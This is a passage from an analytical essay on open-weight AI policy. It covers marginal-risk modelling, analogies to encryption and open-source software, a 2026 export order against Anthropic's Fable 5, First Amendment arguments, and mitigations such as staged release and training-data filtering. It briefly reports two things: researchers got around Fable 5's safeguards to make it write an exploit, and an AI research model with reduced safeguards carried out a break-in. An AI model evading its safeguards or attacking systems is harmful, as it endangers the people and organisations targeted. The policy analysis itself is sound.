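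Adversaries can gain more than defenders under other assumptions. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful for attack, with q at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, release then adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Adversaries would gain more if the model were over about 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders, or if defenders found substitutes much faster than adversaries did. With q at 1 for both, and a λ of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

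Whether release helps on balance also depends on what each group does with the added capability. In an invented example, one unit of capability lets defenders do 10 points of good, sophisticated adversaries do 8 points of harm, and opportunistic misusers do 1 point of harm. After one year, release does 5.0 points of good (10 × 0.50) and 4.1 points of harm (8 × 0.39 + 1 × 1), a net gain of 0.9. If opportunistic misusers did 3 points of harm per unit instead, the result would be a net loss of 1.1.

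Nobody can recall published weights, so Commey also counts the harms that arise from this as a separate loss against release. In the first version of the example, an expected loss of more than 0.9 points from these harms would make withholding better. The full model also includes ordinary benefits of access, such as privacy and lower prices, which could make release the better choice again.

If a hostile state already has a substitute, withholding the model does not reduce what that state can do. It may still stop opportunistic misusers, but it also leaves some defenders without a tool. A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates why defenders may need open weights. The company's security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Hosted commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team did the analysis with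 GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to OpenAI's investigation, the attack came mainly from one of OpenAI's own unreleased research models, which had been running with reduced safeguards. Withholding a model's weights therefore doesn't prevent all the harm it can do. As Commey notes, a single incident can't show how often hosted models refuse defenders, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

Commey also calculates when a staged release gives defenders a real head start. Selected defenders have to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they do so at a rate μ, and the public release comes after τ years, the probability is

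μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's illustrative rates, 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a six-month head start works about 60 per cent of the time and a one-year head start about 70 per cent. If defenders are slow, at 0.5, and adversaries fast, at 4, a year works only 11 per cent of the time. Waiting longer would hardly help, because adversaries usually find a substitute first.

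Commey then compared four policies: hosted access, release to defenders first, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each was best for some of the 2,048 combinations of inputs he tried. Hosted access was best for 18 per cent of them, but this share fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32 per cent when he widened them. Because the percentages depend on the ranges he chose, they don't measure how likely a policy is to be right.

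The formula for added capability makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays the same from month to month, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. The basic version also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, although a hospital may need months. The calculation of defenders' head start further assumes that the groups' searches are independent.

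None of the rates has been measured. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how much harm comes from attackers who could not act without an easy public release. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, but that figure cannot be used to set λ, because it compares the models' release dates, while λ depends on how soon a particular gang or hospital can obtain and use a model.

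The weakest assumption is probably that opportunistic misusers have no substitute. When a rival publishes a comparable model, everyone can download it on the same day. If the average wait for such a release were six months, λ would be at least 2 for all three groups, and one laboratory's decision to publish would matter little, adding at most 0.14 for any group after a year. If every capable developer withheld its weights, λ for opportunistic misusers would fall towards zero, and restriction would affect them most.

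### Where model weights differ from earlier software

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that open AI models will follow the path of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubt that the comparison fully holds. They accept that open weights make it cheaper to build products and let more people look for faults, but they prefer the term "open-access" because outsiders can do much less with weights than with source code.

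Nobel and colleagues' main objection concerns how people improve software. Anyone can propose a change to Linux, and Intel and AMD regularly contribute code that makes it work well on their chips. Programmers who dislike a project's direction can also fork it, meaning they copy the code and develop it separately. Hallquist's company did something similar with DYNA3D. An outsider with the weights of Llama 2 could adapt the model but could not have built Llama 3 from it, because Meta did not release the training data. Nobel and colleagues conclude that Meta keeps control of the model's future. Llama 3.2's licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

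This objection is partly right. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training-data information that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. But Nobel and colleagues go too far when they say that people who have only a model's weights cannot change its architecture. Researchers have replaced much of a Llama model's internal design while reusing its weights. Dissatisfied users can also switch to a rival's model, so Meta controls the future of Llama but not of open AI. And as Nobel and colleagues acknowledge, if weights are harder to build on than source code, that may also hinder people who want to misuse them.

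Weights are also much harder to read than source code. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) judges openness by the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. Releasing weights does least for the freedom to study. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that without the rest of the recipe, auditors can only observe a model's outputs.

Researchers with access to weights have found the internal mechanism behind refusals in 13 chat models, so weights can be studied even though nobody can read them line by line. AlphaFold 2 is also an opaque neural network, but it produced some of the best-measured benefits of any of the tools. Scientists did not have to understand its weights because they could test its predictions in a laboratory. Opacity matters more when testers are trying to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because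 if the ability doesn't appear in a test, they may just not have found the right way to prompt the model.

Models are also more general than the older tools. Livermore could publish DYNA3D and withhold its hydrocodes because they were separate programs. A language model can summarise a patient's notes, write software and help someone break into a computer system, and anyone who downloads it for one of these abilities also gets the others. Seger and colleagues add that users can connect a model to other programs and give it abilities that its developer never tested.

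Generality is not entirely new, since the same encryption protects a bank transfer and a drug deal. A general model also still depends on different complements for different uses, so analysts can assess its risks in hacking and biology separately. Open-weight models also differ from one another. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others. These replies work reasonably well for foreseeable uses but do not help with unforeseen ones, which are more likely with a language model than with a crash simulator.

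Large AI models also cost much more to create than software that one programmer could write, such as PGP. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing needed to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while the two chips needed to run it rented for about $4 an hour. Today's leading models cost far more to train, so a government that wants to restrict them has only a few developers to watch. But publishing the weights also gives people something they could never have made themselves, so it can add more to what they can do.

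Earlier science also produced expensive originals that were cheap to copy. The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion, and anyone can download the result. The high cost of training AI models has not yet left open models far behind closed ones. Mozilla estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. High costs would make restriction more effective if the few companies that can afford to train such models stopped publishing them.

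Developers also find it harder to correct a published model than an ordinary program. A security patch usually helps the person who installs it, but Seger and colleagues observe that a safety update for a model often removes something its users could do before, so some of them will prefer the old version. People who want to misuse the model will certainly prefer it. Ordinary software can also go uncorrected for a long time, though. Thousands of websites left export-grade encryption switched on for fifteen years.

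The best reply is that the main defence against the older tools was to repair their targets, not the tools themselves. Administrators defended against Metasploit by patching the computers it could break into, and they can do the same against an AI agent. Where the target can't be repaired, developers have to act before publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can make a model ten times as resistant to later retraining as adding safeguards afterwards, though it may also reduce some useful abilities.

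The most serious difference is that AI can supply the skill that users of earlier software mostly had to supply themselves. Tools such as Galaxy and Metasploit provided some of it, but users still had to decide what to do next and interpret the results. An AI agent can do much of this for them, so it weakens the skill barrier that limited harm from several older tools.

It is uncertain how far this has gone in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the Active Site trial. Overall completion rates barely differed, but a larger share of novices got through 21 of the 22 monitored steps with language models than without. The novices with language models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

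Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that wrong advice from the models contributed to the trial's result. Many people had taken that result as evidence that hands-on skill is a firm barrier. One task began with planning on a computer, and the models often made mistakes at that stage. Of the 60 participants with language models who requested materials, only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. That rate may overstate how easy the laboratory work was, because people who found a good plan were probably more capable in other ways too. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

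Lab work still slows down professional scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it with experiments. AI changes more in hacking, because many would-be attackers mainly lacked skill.

### The case for continuity

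Some veterans of earlier disputes think these differences will not change the outcome. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security specialist Alec Muffett compares model weights with the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by the telephone company AT&T. Universities received the code under strict licences that many people ignored, and the free alternative Linux eventually made the restrictions pointless. Muffett expects efforts to guard AI models to fail in the same way, as he thinks controls on encryption and copied music did.

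By Muffett's own dates, however, Unix remained restricted from about 1975 to 1995. A delay of twenty years would give defenders ample time to prepare for a dangerous model, and even one year could help. His examples support the view that restrictions on software eventually fail, but people who want to restrict AI models often hope only to delay their spread.

Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, makes a similar argument from experience. About 25 years ago he ordered a copy of the operating system OpenBSD, which arrived in Sri Lanka with a T-shirt printed with the source code of an encryption program. American export law did not apply to the code because a German programmer had written it. Weeraman concludes that the export controls restricted only American companies and their foreign customers. He is right about people who looked for strong encryption, but the controls seem to have slowed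 its adoption among people who weren't looking for it. Opportunistic misusers of AI may be more like the second group.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares open weights to the web, where an open community stopped one company from controlling how people went online. This is a good argument about competition, but we can learn little from it about misuse, because a free browser gave criminals hardly anything they didn't already have. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, Kelkar (2026) argues that the open-source software movement set out to free ordinary computer users but freed developers instead. The same may happen with open weights, since a model like Kimi K3 is of little direct use to someone who cannot run or adapt it.

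Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, asks whether restricting open models is more like restricting nuclear exports or like the old controls on encryption. He notes that the US military already depends heavily on open software, including on Navy warships and missile-warning satellites. It is easier to choose between these analogies for a particular use of AI than for AI as a whole. If misuse still requires materials that governments can guard, the nuclear comparison is useful, and it suggests guarding the materials more closely than the software. If misuse requires only a computer, encryption is the closer comparison in how easily the tool spreads. But encryption's spread was mostly beneficial because encryption protects the people who use it, which image generators and hacking agents do not do.

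## Lessons drawn for open-weight policy, and the disputes over them

The US government has considered restricting published model weights several times since 2023 but has not yet done so. In June 2026 it ordered a company to restrict two models, but these were hosted models that nobody could download. Supporters and opponents of restriction both cite earlier software, but they choose different cases and draw different lessons.

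### From monitoring to an emergency order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models with published weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and replied in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to monitor the marginal risk of open models, track how quickly they caught up with closed ones, and prepare to restrict them if the danger grew.

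NTIA saw that, under this approach, evidence of a dangerous ability may appear only after someone has built or released a model that has it, which is too late if the weights are already public.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips as well as models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, as export law generally exempts information that anyone can obtain. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. In the 1990s, by contrast, the State Department could restrict exports of American encryption even when foreign substitutes were available.

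In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

A year later the same department issued a much broader order. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its *Statement on the US government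 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both products for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that other models could do this, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

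On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two new features of the order. The Commerce Department treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule covered only weights. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

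The order is poor evidence about open weights, because Anthropic could switch its models off in an evening and restore them later, which a developer can't do with weights it has released. It does show that a rule aimed at foreigners can burden Americans too. The encryption controls had the same effect when companies sold one weak version at home and abroad to avoid making two.

### The July dispute and the law now

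Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Its low price and near-frontier performance alarmed American companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and that there was also talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

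On 24 July technology companies published a letter opposing broad restrictions, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). The threatened measures had not been imposed by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had neither banned the models generally nor put their makers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. It was relying more on procurement bans, while American companies tried to block distillation themselves.

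The table combines Zhou's account with a comparison of national rules in Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*.

| Place | Checks before or after release | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary federal review of hacking ability; a safety law in California, with others in New York and Illinois from 2027 | No federal licence to publish; some limits on government purchases of Chinese models |
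| European Union | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and test them and report serious incidents | These duties cover open models too, though less powerful ones escape some paperwork |
| China | Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering a public AI service | Companies still publish leading models |

More than 700 Chinese models had completed registration by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. Their conclusion is a fair reply to people who say any American rule would give China the lead. But China's review also covers political content, so the number of registrations doesn't show that officials test well for hacking or biological risks.

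### Who draws which lesson

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter hosted by Microsoft, compares open weights with the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Its signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny improves safety. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but they want the government to fund shared data and computing and to avoid premature restrictions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also favours openness.

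Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that become more valuable when good models are free. That interest doesn't make them wrong. The history of open-source software supports them well on cost and competition, but less well on security, because outsiders cannot read and correct weights as they can source code. The claim about defenders fits Hugging Face, which could use GLM-5.2 to analyse its break-in, better than a hospital that installs patches late.

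Anthropic was the best-known company not to sign. On 27 July its head, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to deliver.

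Critics suspected a commercial motive. Even before the statement, the Trump adviser David Sacks and others had warned of "regulatory capture", in which large companies obtain safety rules that mainly hinder their competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accused Anthropic of trying to outlaw whatever makes these models useful. The accusation is somewhat persuasive about limits on chips and distillation, since Chinese developers use both to make the models they publish. It is less persuasive about the safety tests in the proposals Amodei welcomed, which would exempt weaker models. Mishcon de Reya found it odd for AI companies to complain about distillation when they had faced lawsuits over training on pirated books.

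The Next Web saw a contradiction between Anthropic's positions in June and July. Anthropic had opposed the order on Fable 5 partly because other models could do the same things, and the letter's signatories used much the same argument for open weights. Amodei also opposed a ban, however, which makes the contradiction smaller. The availability of substitutes is a bigger problem for his proposed tests, which would have little effect if foreign developers could ignore them. He accepts that testing would have to be global and hopes China would join because it also fears biological weapons.

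According to Masnick, OpenAI and Google signed the letter only after their absence had drawn attention. A company's signature may therefore not reflect what it wants.

A third group wants the degree of access to depend on each model's risk. Özcan and colleagues argued for such a tiered approach in 2025, and NTI has proposed one for biological tools. An article in Just Security recommends deciding model by model instead of banning software exports. The approach fits the uneven history of older software better than a single rule would, but it requires someone to assign the tiers. Officials also decided encryption licences case by case, and the resulting uncertainty was one of the main complaints about the licences.

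### Licences to publish weights

The encryption controls are the closest precedent for requiring a licence to publish weights. They slowed the spread of strong encryption mainly because American companies made most of the world's everyday software, but those companies don't dominate open-weight models in the same way. If the US government had refused OpenAI a licence to publish gpt-oss in August 2025, anyone could have downloaded DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3 instead, so the refusal would have delayed sophisticated and opportunistic misusers very little.

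A licence could still have harmed research. Just Security's article points out that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. Foreign scientists could switch to a Chinese model, but anyone studying gpt-oss itself would have no substitute. Celera's contract also suggests that vague conditions can discourage academics who are formally exempt. A licence would achieve more if American open models were well ahead, or if China adopted the same rule.

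A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would miss its target in a different way. Amodei points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But the ban would have stopped the security team at Hugging Face, which is such a business, from using GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to help.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think restrictions also drive foreign customers to Chinese models. They note that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable order and advertised it as free of borders. The order can explain the advertising but not the release, because Z.AI could hardly have built the model in a day. They also cite OpenRouter figures in which Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026, but nearly all of that growth came before the order. Their concern about trust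 is still reasonable, because customers had just seen a leading American model disappear without warning.

### Whether weights are speech

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Ninth Circuit reached much the same conclusion in its better-known *Bernstein* opinion, but later withdrew it. Neither court considered model weights.

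Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these rulings don't extend to weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. He sees weights mainly as instructions to a machine, like the compiled version of a program. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which people write and discuss. They support restricting dangerous models. They also say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect compiled code in Bernstein's case, but the court left that question open.

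The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others told NTIA that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits what the government can do. Later research gives this side some support, because the scientists who found how 13 chat models refuse requests had to study the weights.

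Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use weights to run a model, even if some study them as data. He also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that almost any object conveys information about itself. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. The reply is persuasive for a commercial model that millions of people download to use, but less so for a small model that scientists publish with a paper so that others can check their results.

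Protected speech can still be regulated. In 2001 another federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A restriction could also violate users' rights even if weights are not speech. Rozenshtein compares this to banning a video game, whose compiled code is not itself speech. He thinks the problem would rarely arise, since most people can use a hosted model. But hosted models don't work for people who must keep their data private or whose requests every host refuses.

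A Chinese company publishing from Beijing can't claim First Amendment protection, but Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 1965 in a case about communist propaganda sent by post. If weights are speech, a ban on downloading Kimi K3 might violate it.

In October 2026, Vagle still considered the question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), but he recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The judges in Bernstein's case had looked for clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court, and a new scheme could include all three. The order on Fable 5 would be a bad template, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons when it took effect. Mark and Scher think a careful scheme could survive a court challenge if Congress authorised it,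 but they worry that the required procedures would be too slow for AI.

### Controls on chips and hosting

Chips are a better target for restrictions than weights in one respect, because nobody can copy them. Uranium and plutonium can't be copied either, and they limit the spread of nuclear weapons more than any physics code does. Restricting chips mainly delays developers in China, which also delays everyone waiting for their next open model, including scientists and criminals elsewhere. It does nothing about models that are already public.

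Analysts disagree about how much delay the controls have caused. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that well-designed ones slow China's progress and raise its costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the narrowing gap as evidence that the controls have failed.

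A narrowing gap is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips; they might have caught up. The difference from nuclear weapons is clearer. A nuclear weapon needs a roughly fixed amount of material, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Amodei himself says that distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade the controls. Chip controls therefore look like a way to delay Chinese developers by months. They also deprive Chinese scientists of computing for harmless research, a loss nobody seems to have measured.

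Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are another possible chokepoint. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so most people who want to use it have to rent access. Hosts could check their customers and close accounts used to prepare attacks. This would hinder people who misuse the largest models opportunistically, but not groups with their own servers or anyone satisfied with a model that runs on a gaming computer. The campaign against Cobalt Strike servers suggests that determined criminals would soon move to another host or tool.

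Making companies liable merely for hosting a Chinese model would do much more harm, because university groups and small firms would lose cheap access while well-equipped attackers could carry on. Monitoring for abuse would let legitimate users keep their access, although some of them chose open models to avoid being watched.

Removing files from download sites makes the most sense for image models built to imitate real people. The Oxford researchers counted nearly 35,000 of these variants on public sites, where anyone could find them. Skilled offenders could still make their own, but taking the variants down would hinder many others and do almost no harm to science.

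### A head start for defenders

Anthropic used a form of staged release when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected security partners. OpenAI did something similar in June, when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A developer of an open model could first give defenders hosted access, then publish the weights on a fixed later date.

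The best precedent is the publication deadline for software flaws, which gives software makers a specific flaw to fix and a reason to hurry. AI models that find flaws can similarly give defenders a list of flaws to fix. In biology, a few months of lead time would help much less, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

A six-month head start is a sensible upper limit for hacking tools, because the lag AISI measured suggests that a rival's weights may well be available by then. With Commey's illustrative rates, a head start that long succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. It would hold back opportunistic misusers for all six months, but sophisticated ones only until they found a substitute.

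Early users should get access to a hosted model rather than a copy of the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Vetting customers did not keep Cobalt Strike out of criminals' hands either.

Staged release also delays some people who have good reasons for wanting the model. Researchers who need to examine the weights cannot start until they are published. Small organisations are unlikely to be among the chosen defenders, though they benefit if their software suppliers are chosen. In June the US government approved Mythos 5 first for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a foreign hospital had to wait even if it faced the same attackers.

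### Filtering the training data

Developers could instead publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material. The leading experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. To find this text, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small AI model to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

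The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge with further training, as someone who had downloaded the weights might. The models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few dozen steps.

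But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, so a model connected to a search engine could look up some of what it had not learned. This matters more now than it would have in 2023, because AI agents now search routinely. The filtered models were also very small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at working out missing facts from what they have learned.

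Leaving viral genomes out of Evo 2's training data had a similar effect, which further training only partly reversed. The two cases suggest that filtering delays a well-equipped laboratory much less than it delays people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model.

Most scientists would lose nothing from filtering, but virologists and vaccine researchers would get a worse tool. A developer could reduce this problem by offering them an unfiltered version through a website. Filtering is also much less useful against hacking, because a model that can write and repair software has already learned most of what an attacker needs. Amodei mentions another possible method, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with AE Studio.

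### Thresholds based on marginal risk

A release threshold would let developers publish any model unless it added too much to what people could already do. OpenAI applied this idea when it tested gpt-oss. The threshold would delay only the most capable releases. Small research models would fall below it, but a university group with an unusually capable biological model might struggle to pay for the testing.

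The Fable 5 order shows what can happen without such a comparison. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique that worried the government gave an attacker only what eight other models could also provide. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for scoring methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. One criterion, how far a method takes the user beyond existing tools, measures marginal risk. The others are how many kinds of attack the method enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

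The hardest problem remains choosing the baseline against which to compare a new model. Under the 2025 rule, American closed models would have needed no export licence if they were weaker than the best open one, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American rule by publishing a stronger model. This exemption was reasonable for an export control, which achieves little when buyers have substitutes. It would be a poor way to decide whether a new model is safe to publish, because each release would justify the next. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date.

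The European Union uses a simpler test, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Officials can check that figure more easily than they can estimate harm, but it doesn't reflect whether substitutes are available, and a small biological model can be more dangerous than a large chatbot. A computing threshold works better for deciding which models to test than which to release.

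### Safeguards outside the model

Downstream controls, such as screening DNA orders, would hinder research least because scientists could keep using the models. Screening creates an obstacle for anyone who needs to buy synthetic DNA, and legitimate customers would face some checks and an occasional delay. After existing software missed AI-designed proteins, Microsoft's researchers and the software makers improved the screening within months. Screening does little against a state with its own DNA synthesis machines, or against buyers who can find a supplier that does not screen.

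The NCSC found that good basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of the recent attacks it had seen involving AI agents. Helping badly protected organisations is therefore an attractive policy whatever governments decide about weights. Automatic updates, for example, make a hospital safer from attackers using either GLM-5.2 or Metasploit. But someone has to pay for the updates and staff, and many of the organisations that most need them have the least money.

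The letter's signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, and downstream controls fit that request well when the harm can be repaired. Amodei's example of a pandemic virus is harder, because waiting for the harm to be demonstrated could lead to a great many deaths. Screening can happen before anyone has made the virus, but it would have to cover nearly all suppliers to work reliably. For sexual images of real people, there is no comparable control between the software and the harm.
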